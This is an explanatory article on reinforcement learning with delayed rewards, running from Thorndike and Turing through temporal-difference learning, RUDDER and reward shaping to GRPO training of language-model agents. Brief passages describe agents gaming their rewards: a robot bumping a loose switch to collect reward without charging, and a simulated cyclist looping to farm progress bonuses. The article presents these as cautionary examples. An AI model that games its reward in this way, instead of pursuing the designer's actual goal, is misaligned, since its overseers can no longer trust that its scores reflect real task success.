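# Reinforcement learning from delayed rewards and punishments given by human judges

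## Learning from reward and punishment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates its behaviour, and learns to do more of what tends to bring high numbers and less of what tends to bring low ones. It is never told the right answer. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The number may come from a line of code, an instrument, another program, or a person who watches and judges.

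From the late nineteenth century on, psychologists taught cats, pigeons and other animals to unlock boxes and play games using only rewards and punishments, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Edward Thorndike summarized such results in the "law of effect": when a situation recurs, an animal is more likely to repeat a response that was closely followed by satisfaction, and less likely to repeat one that was followed by discomfort. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective on forty years in the field, Barto (2019) calls this the basic principle of reinforcement learning, though he acknowledges that psychologists dispute the law and have amended it.

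### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a battery charger in cell 5. The robot is the *agent*, the system that learns. Its *state* is its current situation, which in this example is the number of its cell. In each state it takes an *action*: move left, move right or wait. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action, which can be deterministic ("always move right") or probabilistic ("move right with probability 0.9").

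The robot receives a *reward*, a single number, after every action. In the robot example, a move has a reward of −1 because it drains the battery, and waiting has a reward of 0. A move that ends at the charger instead has a reward of +10 and finishes the run. A negative reward is called a *punishment*, and it differs mathematically from other rewards only in its sign.

Start the robot in cell 1 and let it move right four times. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and +10. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, and plain addition gives 7. Usually, though, later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's worth once for every further step of delay:

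return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, the trip's discounted total is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, gives two reasons for discounting: the intuition that cash now is better than cash later, and the fact that an endless series of rewards may not have a finite sum without it.

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. For a robot that always moves right, the values are:

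| Discount factor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 4.58 | 6.2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Each entry is the reward for the next move plus γ times the value of the cell to the right. At γ = 0.9, for instance, cell 3 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

The corridor and the rewards are the same in every row of the table. Waiting forever has a return of 0, so the trip is worth making only when its return is above 0. An agent with γ = 0 is *myopic*, meaning it counts only the reward for its present action. A myopic robot in cell 1 does best by standing still. At γ = 0.5, the trip is worth making from cell 2 but not from cell 1.

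Actions have values too. The *advantage* of an action is how much more it is worth than what the agent does on average in that state. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the robot tosses a coin in cell 3 to go left or right, but moves right everywhere else. Cell 3 is now worth about 5.13. Going right is worth 8, an advantage of +2.87, and going left is worth 2.25, an advantage of −2.87.

Moving left is a mistake, even though it still has a positive value because the robot eventually reaches the charger. The immediate reward is −1 whichever move the coin flip selects, so that reward alone cannot distinguish the good move from the bad one. The moves differ only in how soon the robot receives the +10. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a reward is the problem of *credit assignment*.

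### Evaluation and instruction

A reward indicates how good an action was but, unlike an instruction, does not specify what to do instead. The Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl*, a university teaching page, compares the reward to a grade in a class, which goes up and down with the quality of the work but does not show the student how to answer any question.

Most machine learning systems learn from instruction. In supervised learning, every training example is labeled with the correct output, and the system adjusts itself to bring its own output closer to the label. Barto distinguishes this process, which he calls error correction, from trial and error. Researchers confused the two for years. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who built an early neural network, described its learning as trial and error, although it was correcting itself against known answers. According to Barto, researchers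 largely stopped studying trial-and-error learning during this period, partly because they thought they were already studying it.

A teacher needs to know much less to evaluate behaviour than to specify it. A film critic can dislike a film without knowing how to make a better one. Barto extends the comparison, noting that the critic could judge the film by its effect on an audience without even seeing it. Similarly, an observer can rate an arm movement without knowing anything about the nerve signals that produced it. Evaluation can therefore train behaviour that nobody knows how to specify, which is the main reason to use it despite its drawbacks.

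One drawback is that the agent has to find alternative actions itself. If the robot in the corridor only ever waits, it keeps receiving rewards of zero and can't learn from them that there is a charger. Barto compares the process to natural selection, which also needs variety to select from.

The other drawback is that an evaluation carries little information. If one of 1,000 equally likely actions is correct, an instructor who names it conveys about 10 bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A critic who replies "right" or "wrong" to a guess conveys at most 1 bit. After a blind first guess, the reply conveys only about a hundredth of a bit on average, because it will almost certainly be "wrong" and leave 999 candidates.

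### Turing's child machine

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing (1948) compared "unorganised" machines to the cortex of an infant and discussed educating them with rewards and punishments. In one case, he continued the education until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, an early computer design.

Barto quotes the rule for a "pleasure-pain" machine of this kind. The machine has a table of what to do in each configuration, with some entries missing. When it reaches a missing entry, it fills the gap with a random choice, marks the entry as tentative and acts on it. A pain stimulus cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus makes them all permanent. The rule is very blunt, because if nine tentative choices were sound and the tenth brought the pain, the machine cancels all ten.

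Turing returned to the idea two years later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game. He suggested writing a simpler program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. A punishment signal should make the events that "shortly preceded" it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal should make the events that led up to it more likely to recur. Turing added that these definitions do not assume the machine has feelings. He had tried the method on one such child machine and taught it "a few things", but thought his teaching too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

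Turing wrote that if the teacher has no other means of communicating with the pupil, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". He qualified this with "roughly speaking", which is fair because a signal that can only be a reward or a punishment carries at most one bit, but a score out of ten can carry about three, and the timing of a signal may also carry information. His limit is still right to within an order of magnitude.

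Turing's example was "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. He wrote that a child who had to discover the text by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", "would probably feel very sore indeed". Arithmetic supports this, since twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among about a million, and even a single line of verse has far more possible wordings than that.

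The limit applies only when rewards and punishments are the teacher's sole means of communicating with the machine. Turing thought they could "at best" be a part of the teaching, and he wanted additional "unemotional" channels. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and would then teach mostly through those orders, with far fewer rewards and punishments.

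Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, though able to some extent to predict its behaviour. Barto likewise allows the critic not to know what is going on inside the learner.

### Signal, source and goal

The reward signal, its source and the designer's goal are separate, though they are easy to confuse in the corridor example. The reward *signal* is the number the robot receives, here +10. The *source* is whatever issues that number, such as a contact switch on the charger. The *goal* is what the designer wants, which is a robot with a full battery.

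If a wire works loose, the robot receives no +10 when it docks, closes the switch and charges. The signal has failed, and the robot will learn to avoid a working charger. If the wiring is sound but the switch closes at the slightest bump, the robot can knock against the charger without docking, receive +10 and get its full return of 4.58 while its battery runs flat. The signal and source both work as built, but the designer chose a source that does not track the goal, and the algorithm learns only from the signal.

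Barto regards this as a hazard of any method that optimises. He cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who used the story of the monkey's paw to warn of a device that grants what one asks for and "not what you should have asked for". Barto is somewhat reassured that engineers have used optimisation for centuries and learned to manage its risks. He also thinks perverse results matter less while the learning stays inside a simulation, as it did in the best-known applications when he wrote in 2019. That reassurance does not apply to a robot that learns in a real corridor with people in it.

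The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the agent's objective with the designer's. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the reward function as "a direct function of the goal", since maximising it is the agent's objective. This is true by definition of the agent's objective, but true of the designer's only if the designer chose the reward function well. Researchers also disagree about whether a suitable reward can capture every goal. The same entry cites David Silver and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that the approach is universal, and notes that others doubt the framing is useful.

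Reward can also come from a person. A *human judge* is anyone whose evaluation becomes the agent's reward, and a *trainer* is a judge who reacts live to the agent's behaviour. The trainer is often also the person who has the goal, but the rewards they give can still fail to match it. For example, someone who wants the robot at the charger may press "good" because it seemed to be trying hard, or may press the wrong button.

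### A language model as the agent

A language model produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of one. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens. Researchers define the state, action and reward for such a model in two ways. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Every reward is zero until the last token, when the model gets a grade between 0 and 1 for success. In *RAPID* (2025), the state is the prompt, the action is the entire reply, and the reward is based on a check of the finished output, such as whether the final answer is correct.

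Practitioners use both token notation and whole-reply notation. The RLHF Book's *RL Implementation & Practice*, a lecture from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses token notation for the calculation that adjusts the model and whole-reply notation for the reward. The reward may come from an automatic check, as in mathematics, or from a *reward model*, a learned model that predicts what a human judge would say. In the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model scores each completed reply.

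Treating the whole reply as one action formally removes the delay, because the reward follows immediately, but a 400-token reply still contains 400 choices and gets only one grade. If each token were a step and the discount factor γ were 0.99, the first token would receive less than 2% of that grade. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* adds up the rewards without a discount, so every token gets the same return, whether it is a comma or the decisive step of a proof.

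Turing's ceiling applies here almost unchanged. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, calculate that *k* pass-or-fail attempts at a problem give a model at most *k* bits of useful information, whereas supervised training draws a signal from every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, says that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive a single number at the end. Its author finds it puzzling that the training works at all.

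Morris and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from the few bits of information in a reward partly because those bits are relevant to the task. A worked solution also contains details that have no bearing on the answer, such as its writer's habits of phrasing, and does not mark which parts matter. A reward varies only with what matters, and the effects of everything else cancel out over many attempts. The researchers tested this by training very few of the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour, in a model with more than seven billion. On a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model scored 76%. Training 13 parameters raised the score to 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised training. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%.

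Thirteen numbers are too few to encode a course in arithmetic, so the model must have had most of the skill already. Morris and colleagues note that models of this family may have been trained on similar problems earlier. Turing's limit on how much rewards and punishments can teach is severe for a pupil that starts blank, as his child machine was meant to, like a notebook with "lots of blank sheets". But a pupil who already knows "Casabianca" by heart needs only a few signals to learn that this is the poem to recite.

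Two difficulties remain even when source and goal match. The first is that the reward comes late. The robot receives its +10 three moves after its first step, which scored −1, and a language model may receive its grade after hundreds of thousands of tokens, with no indication of which ones earned it. The second is that people do not naturally produce numbers. Someone watching the robot says "no, the other way", laughs, or looks at a phone, and somebody then has to convert that reaction to a number on a scale where a step scores −1 and reaching the charger scores +10.

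## How a late reward reaches earlier actions

Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961. He wrote that in a game such as chess, "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and the win has to be credited to some of them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) finds that researchers agree informally on what credit is, but not on how to measure it mathematically. Most algorithms measure credit by an action's value or its advantage.

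Deciding which earlier actions deserve credit for a late reward is called temporal credit assignment. The word "temporal" distinguishes this problem from deciding which internal parts of a network deserve the credit. Richard Sutton used the term in the title of his 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Delay, sparsity and noise

A late reward is easy to confuse with a rare or unreliable one. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often mixes up late and rare rewards.

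In one example of delay, an agent picks up a key in one room and needs it for a door much later. The agent may be rewarded for opening the door in every run, but always long after it picked up the key. The key is worthless if the agent never goes to the door, so the credit for picking it up depends on what the agent does afterwards. In other cases the outcome is already settled but the learner finds out late, as when a student hands in an exam and waits two months for the mark. Nothing the student does in those months affects the mark, so a learner in that position has to ignore everything that happened in between.

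A combination lock has sparse rewards but no delay. It opens as soon as someone enters the right code, but if there are 1,000 possible codes, almost every attempt earns nothing.

Noise can slow learning even when rewards are immediate and frequent. If one slot machine pays out 55% of the time and another 45%, a player needs roughly 200 pulls on each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, because any single payout is mostly luck.

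In real tasks, rewards are usually both late and rare. A language model that gets one grade for a long reply is rewarded late, and if the problem is hard, it is also rewarded rarely.

### Waiting for the return, or learning from the next state

Consider five states in a row, A to E. The agent starts in A and moves one state to the right at each step. The step out of E earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, or *episode*. Every other step earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are 1 for E, 0.9 for D, 0.81 for C, 0.73 for B and 0.66 for A. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for every state and corrects the estimates as it goes.

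The simplest method is to wait until the episode ends. The agent then works out the return that followed each state and moves its estimate for that state part of the way towards that return. The fraction it moves is the *step size*, written α (alpha), which is 0.5 in this example. After one episode the estimate for E is 0.5 and the estimate for A is half of 0.66, or 0.33. This is the *Monte Carlo* method, named after the general technique of estimating a quantity by averaging random samples.

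*Temporal-difference learning* does not wait. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first general account of it. Someone who is expecting a parcel on Tuesday and reads on Monday that it is stuck at a depot can revise the estimate immediately, without waiting for the parcel. Likewise, the agent corrects its estimate for one state as soon as it reaches the next, using the estimate it already has for that next state:

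δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, r is the reward for the step, and V is the current estimate of a state's value. The *temporal-difference error*, δ (delta), is the gap between the old estimate, V(s), and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old V(s).

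In the first episode, the agent steps from A to B. The reward is 0 and both estimates are 0, so δ is 0 and V(A) doesn't change. The same happens at B, C and D. At E the reward is 1, so δ is 1 and V(E) rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from D leads to E, whose estimate is now 0.5, so V(D) rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The reward's effect moves back one state per episode and reaches A in the fifth, when V(A) rises to 0.02.

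The temporal-difference error helps the agent choose actions as well as evaluate states, because it also indicates how good the last action was. In the corridor example, cell 3 has a value of 5.13 when the robot tosses a coin there. If the robot goes right, it receives a reward of −1 for the move and reaches a cell with a value of 10, so δ = −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 5.13 = 2.87. This is exactly the advantage of going right, and the robot has it after one step, before it reaches the charger. However, the calculation uses the true values, which the robot first has to learn.

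An agent can also learn a value for every action in every state, written Q(s, a). Christopher Watkins introduced the best-known method of this kind, Q-learning, in his Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The error in Q-learning has the same form, except that the estimate for the next state is the highest Q among the actions available there.

### Eligibility traces

The temporal-difference method can pass a reward back over many steps at once if the agent keeps a fading record of where it has been. This record is the *eligibility trace*, a number e(s) for each state. All traces start each episode at 0. At every step the agent adds 1 to the trace of the state it is leaving, computes δ as before, and then applies two rules to every state, in the order that a Technical University of Denmark lecture, DTU Compute's *Lecture 12 handout* (2025), gives:

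V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

e(s) ← γλe(s)

The trace parameter λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how fast a state's trace fades. With λ = 0, the trace disappears after one step, which gives the one-step version above. With λ = 1, the trace fades only through the discount factor, which gives a result close to Monte Carlo.

With λ = 0.8, each trace shrinks by a factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per step. When the agent leaves E for the first time, the traces are 1 for E, 0.72 for D, 0.52 for C, 0.37 for B and 0.27 for A. The error is 1 and the step size is 0.5, so each state's estimate rises by half its trace. The table compares the estimates under each method.

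| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| One-step, 1 episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trace of 0.8, 1 episode | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo, 1 episode | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| One-step, 5 episodes | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Trace of 0.8, 5 episodes | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Monte Carlo, 5 episodes | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

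A trace gives more credit to recent actions, on the guess that they caused the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that most methods rely on this guess and that it is wrong when the decisive action came early. If the agent picked up the key twenty steps before it opened the door, the trace for picking up the key has shrunk to 0.72²⁰, or about 0.14%, of its starting size, while the aimless steps just before the door have nearly full traces. The agent needs extra episodes to correct this mistake, including some in which it takes aimless steps without the key and earns nothing from them.

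### What delay costs

Monte Carlo does best in the table because nothing in the row is random, so each return is exactly the true value. Suppose instead that the agent makes one choice at the start, that the better option adds 1 to the final reward, and that ten coin tosses before the reward each add or subtract 1. The return now has a variance of 10, and the agent needs about 80 tries of each option before the difference is clear. With 1,000 tosses, it needs about 8,000. A delay therefore slows Monte Carlo learning only by adding randomness to the return.

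Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, write this out for the general case. If Var(s, a) is the variance of the return after action a in state s, then

Var(s, a) = Var[r] + γ²( E[Var(s′, a′)] + Var[Q(s′, a′)] )

where E is an average over what may happen next, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The terms cover, in order, luck in the immediate reward, luck in everything after the next action, and luck in which state and action come next. Monte Carlo learning includes all of it. One-step temporal-difference learning replaces everything after the next action with a fixed estimate, so the middle term disappears and the updates are steadier.

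The drawback is bias, because the fixed estimate may be wrong. In each of the first four episodes in the row, the agent moved its estimate for A towards 0, although the true value was 0.66. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that when all estimates start at 0, the first correction to reach a state *k* steps before the end has a size of at most the reward multiplied by α to the power *k* + 1. With α = 0.5 and a delay of 20 steps, that is about half a millionth of the reward. Traces with λ below 1 don't solve the problem, because they also shrink exponentially with distance. The researchers conclude that the number of updates this kind of learning needs grows exponentially with the delay.

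The row of states supports only a weaker conclusion. The first correction to V(A) is tiny, but later ones are larger, and V(A) reaches half its true value in the ninth episode. A row four times as long, with 20 states, would take 39 episodes to reach the same point, about four times as many. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown is milder for an agent that always takes the same path. Their claim is about agents that take different paths because of chance or exploration, so an episode often doesn't revisit the states updated in the previous one.

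A newer result suggests that rare rewards can slow learning much more than late ones. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities to catch a target. Most of the reward depends on how close the agent is to the target at the end, and a small penalty discourages effort along the way. Learning time grew exponentially with the square of the agent's initial distance from the target. By their formula, an agent whose first attempts end five target-widths away needs roughly a thousand times as long to learn as one whose attempts end three away. Splitting the same movement into more steps did not have this effect. The agent first learned to reach the target and later learned to take a straight path to it, and the second phase was comparatively short.

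The model leaves out the main problem with delay, however. Vastola and Rajan assume so many episodes and such small updates that luck averages out completely. Every step also contributes equally to the final position, so the agent doesn't have to find one important action among many irrelevant ones. Their result is good evidence that delay alone need not severely hinder learning, but it does not cover a long delay full of unrelated events, the case Arjona-Medina and colleagues had in mind.

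### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

*RUDDER*, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", changes the rewards instead of the rule for passing them back. A neural network with a memory reads each episode and predicts the total return after each step. The change in that prediction becomes the reward for that step.

Suppose that one episode in ten ends with an open door and a reward of 1, and that the share rises to six in ten once the agent has the key. The predicted reward starts at 0.1, rises to 0.6 when the agent picks up the key and reaches 1 when it opens the door. Picking up the key therefore receives a reward of 0.5 immediately, opening the door receives 0.4, and the first step receives the initial 0.1. If the agent takes the key but then fails to open the door, the failure receives −0.6 and the total is 0.

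The new rewards must add up to the original return in every episode, so a correction at the end makes up any difference caused by the network's errors. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies then stay the same, however poor the network's predictions are. They also prove that if the predictions are perfect, no action changes the rewards the agent can expect later, so the agent can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards. Because the predictions depend on how the agent behaves, the network has to keep learning as the policy improves.

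The researchers tested RUDDER on three small tasks, each designed to expose a weakness in an existing approach. In one, a time bomb goes off at the end of the episode. The agent can run away immediately and collect small, certain rewards, or lose a little on each step towards the bomb and try to defuse it, which half the time brings a reward of 1,000 at the end. In another, called Trace-Back, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair brings −50 at step 2 and +150 at step 20, while any other pair brings +50 at step 2 and nothing more. RUDDER needed the fewest episodes to reach 90% of the best possible average return at every delay tested, and its lead over temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces grew exponentially with the delay.

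The results on 52 Atari video games were less dramatic. Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm, PPO, gave a higher final score in 29 games and a lower one in 23. If each game were equally likely to go either way, RUDDER would win at least 29 about a quarter of the time. The gains were considerable in four games that the researchers had chosen for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling. They acknowledge that the extra network takes time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and may assign spurious rewards, so the method might not help when rewards are prompt.

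Other researchers have since divided returns in different ways. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), one method fits a reward to every step so that the rewards sum to the return, another gives each step an equal share, and a third fits rewards for a random selection of steps. The same ambiguity affects all three. If a two-step episode earns 1, the credit could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each, and only other episodes can show which is right. *SpikeCredit* (2026), which proposes carrying the information forward with brain-like spiking networks, still calls delayed rewards a fundamental challenge.

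### Adding rewards along the way

A designer who knows something about the task can reward progress directly. Researchers call this *shaping*, and it is risky. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

If the agent in the row of five states can also step backwards, and gets a bonus of 0.5 for each step forward, its best policy is never to finish. From E, finishing is worth 1.5, while moving back and forth between D and E forever is worth about 2.37. A designer who adds this bonus creates a *positive reward cycle*, and a person who praises each step in the right direction can create one just as easily.

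The mistake is to pay for progress without charging for its loss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids it. The designer gives every state a *potential*, written Φ (phi), which can be any number and would normally be higher for more promising states. The extra reward for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

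Suppose the potentials in the row are 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.8 for D and 1 for E, with 0 for the end. A step from D to E now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.1, and a step back brings a penalty of 0.28, so going round the loop always gives a net penalty.

The bonuses cannot change which policy is best, because their discounted sum is the same for every route from A, whether it goes straight to the end, takes detours, or never gets there. Along any path, each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels. That leaves the potential at the end, which is 0, minus the potential at the start, for a total of −0.2.

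A reward based on a potential is also the only safe kind to add when the designer knows nothing more about the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that any other kind of added reward may make an inferior policy look best in some task. The paper traces several well-known shaping failures to rewards that are not based on a potential, and shows how to construct potentials from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals.

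The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the agent will find it. If the potentials equal the true values, each step forward in the row has a total reward of 0 and each step back has a negative total, so even a myopic agent would go the right way. But a designer who knew the true values would have little need for the agent to learn them. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. Whether the bonuses help or hinder learning therefore depends on how well the designer guessed the true values.

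In practice, potential-based shaping may give only a small head start. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, learning was much less sensitive to the size of the potential-based bonuses, which spares the designer some tuning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping leaves the original late reward in place, so an agent may still need a very long time to learn about it. On Trace-Back, RUDDER was much faster than shaping with any of the three potentials they tried.

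### What discounting does to a distant reward

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its value in about seven steps, and with γ = 0.99 in about 69. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 and less than 0.003% at γ = 0.9.

Discounting is harmless when it doesn't change the ranking of policies. In the original row, the reward of 1 is worth only 0.66 from A, but there is no other reward, so the agent should still collect it. Discounting can change the ranking when an early reward competes with a larger late one, or when the agent has to take a penalty now to get a reward later.

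Trace-Back has both features. Without discounting, the right pair of moves is worth 100 and any other pair 50. Counting from step 2, when the first reward arrives, the late reward of 150 is 18 steps away. At γ = 0.99 the right pair is still worth more, about 75 against 50. At γ = 0.95 it is worth about 10, and at γ = 0.9 its value is negative. The two options are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.978. With a lower discount factor, an agent that learns perfectly will choose the wrong moves, and more training won't change this because those moves maximize its discounted reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues used γ = 1 in all their experiments.

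A designer may still choose a lower γ than the task calls for, because it makes the returns less noisy and the learning steadier. In the variance formula above, γ² multiplies everything after the immediate reward. A smaller λ also reduces the noise, and it doesn't change which policy is best when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, as in the row.

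## Language-model agents that get one verdict at the end of a task

A language-model agent repeatedly writes some text, calls a tool such as a search engine, and reads the result. Each round is a *turn*. At the end of the task, a checker typically gives a single reward, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. A written solution to a hard competition math problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more. An agent's attempt at a task takes 10 to over 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

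### From one verdict to a number for every token

A common training method for such models is *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and because it picks its tokens partly at random, the attempts differ. The checker gives each attempt a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

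advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and a failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, about −0.58. GRPO gives every token the model wrote in an attempt that attempt's advantage.

The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens with a negative one. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model. The model then makes new attempts.

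The size of the credit depends on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Successes out of 8 | Each token of a success | Each token of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. For a task the model solves 1% of the time, about 92% of groups contain no success, while for a task it solves half the time, fewer than 1% of groups have the same result on all eight attempts. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called DAPO that leaves out groups with identical results and draws more groups with mixed results.

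Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the credits in the example +0.75 and −0.25. The original also averages the loss over the tokens of each attempt, so a token in a 10,000-token failure is penalized a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token failure, while DAPO weights all tokens equally.

### Good steps in failures, bad steps in successes

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways in which uniform credit, which gives every step in an attempt the same score, fails. It penalizes correct steps in failed attempts and rewards unnecessary steps in successful ones. For example, a household robot might have to wash a mug and put it on a shelf. If it washes the mug but leaves it in a drawer, the washing gets −0.58 along with the mistake. If it opens and closes the fridge three times before doing everything correctly,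 the fridge steps get +1.73.

This still works to a degree, because the errors tend to cancel out. Suppose half of all attempts include a useful step, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall success rate is still 25%. The useful step gets −0.58 in the 60% of its attempts that fail, but its average credit is about +0.35, while a step that makes no difference averages 0. A few dozen attempts are enough to tell the two steps apart. If the useful step's effect were a tenth as large, it would take thousands.

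The noise gets worse as tasks get longer and each step matters less, though it is unclear by how much. Zhang estimates in one passage that each action's signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single turn, but says in another that no universal multiplier exists. The second statement is safer because the noise also depends on how the attempts vary. In experiments with the RAGEN training system, agents trained with one reward per attempt began repeating the same safe actions, which the researchers called an "echo trap".

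According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training methods for language models still wait for the complete outcome and give every token the same signal. Zhang classifies the alternatives by the size of the unit that gets credit, from a token to a whole turn, and by how they calculate the credit. The calculation matters more here because it determines what can go wrong.

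### Estimating the chance of success along the way

A *critic* is a second network that estimates the value of each point in an attempt. In a pass-or-fail task without discounting, that value is the chance of success. A step's credit is the change in the estimate, much as in temporal-difference learning. PPO, which predates GRPO, uses a critic. The critic takes up memory, since it may be as large as the model it assists, and its estimates can be wrong.

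Two test environments dominate this research. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, such as cooling an item and putting it away. WebShop simulates an online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier ALFWorld results for PPO and GRPO. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, PPO succeeded on 54.4% of tasks and GRPO on 72.8%. With 7 billion parameters, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 77.6%, but the gap was smaller than the variation between GRPO's training runs.

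*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) likewise finds neither method uniformly better. Critics helped when the computing budget was small, even counting the computation used to train them. With a large budget, GRPO matched PPO's performance using less computation. In the paper's experiments with agents that use a computer terminal, generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated computing time. A critic is more attractive when attempts take a lot of computation to generate, because it helps the agent learn more from each one.

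A critic is needed only during training, so it can also use information that the agent will never have. In a method called SWEET-RL, the critic sees the correct answer when it evaluates each turn, but the agent learns to act without that answer.

### Paying for steps

An *outcome reward* is a single reward for the final result. A *process reward* is a reward for an intermediate step, such as one line of a proof, and usually comes from a model trained to judge whether steps are correct. People can label that model's training examples, but this is expensive. A system called Math-Shepherd labels them automatically by having a model continue from each step several times. If enough of the continuations reach the right answer, it labels the step as correct.

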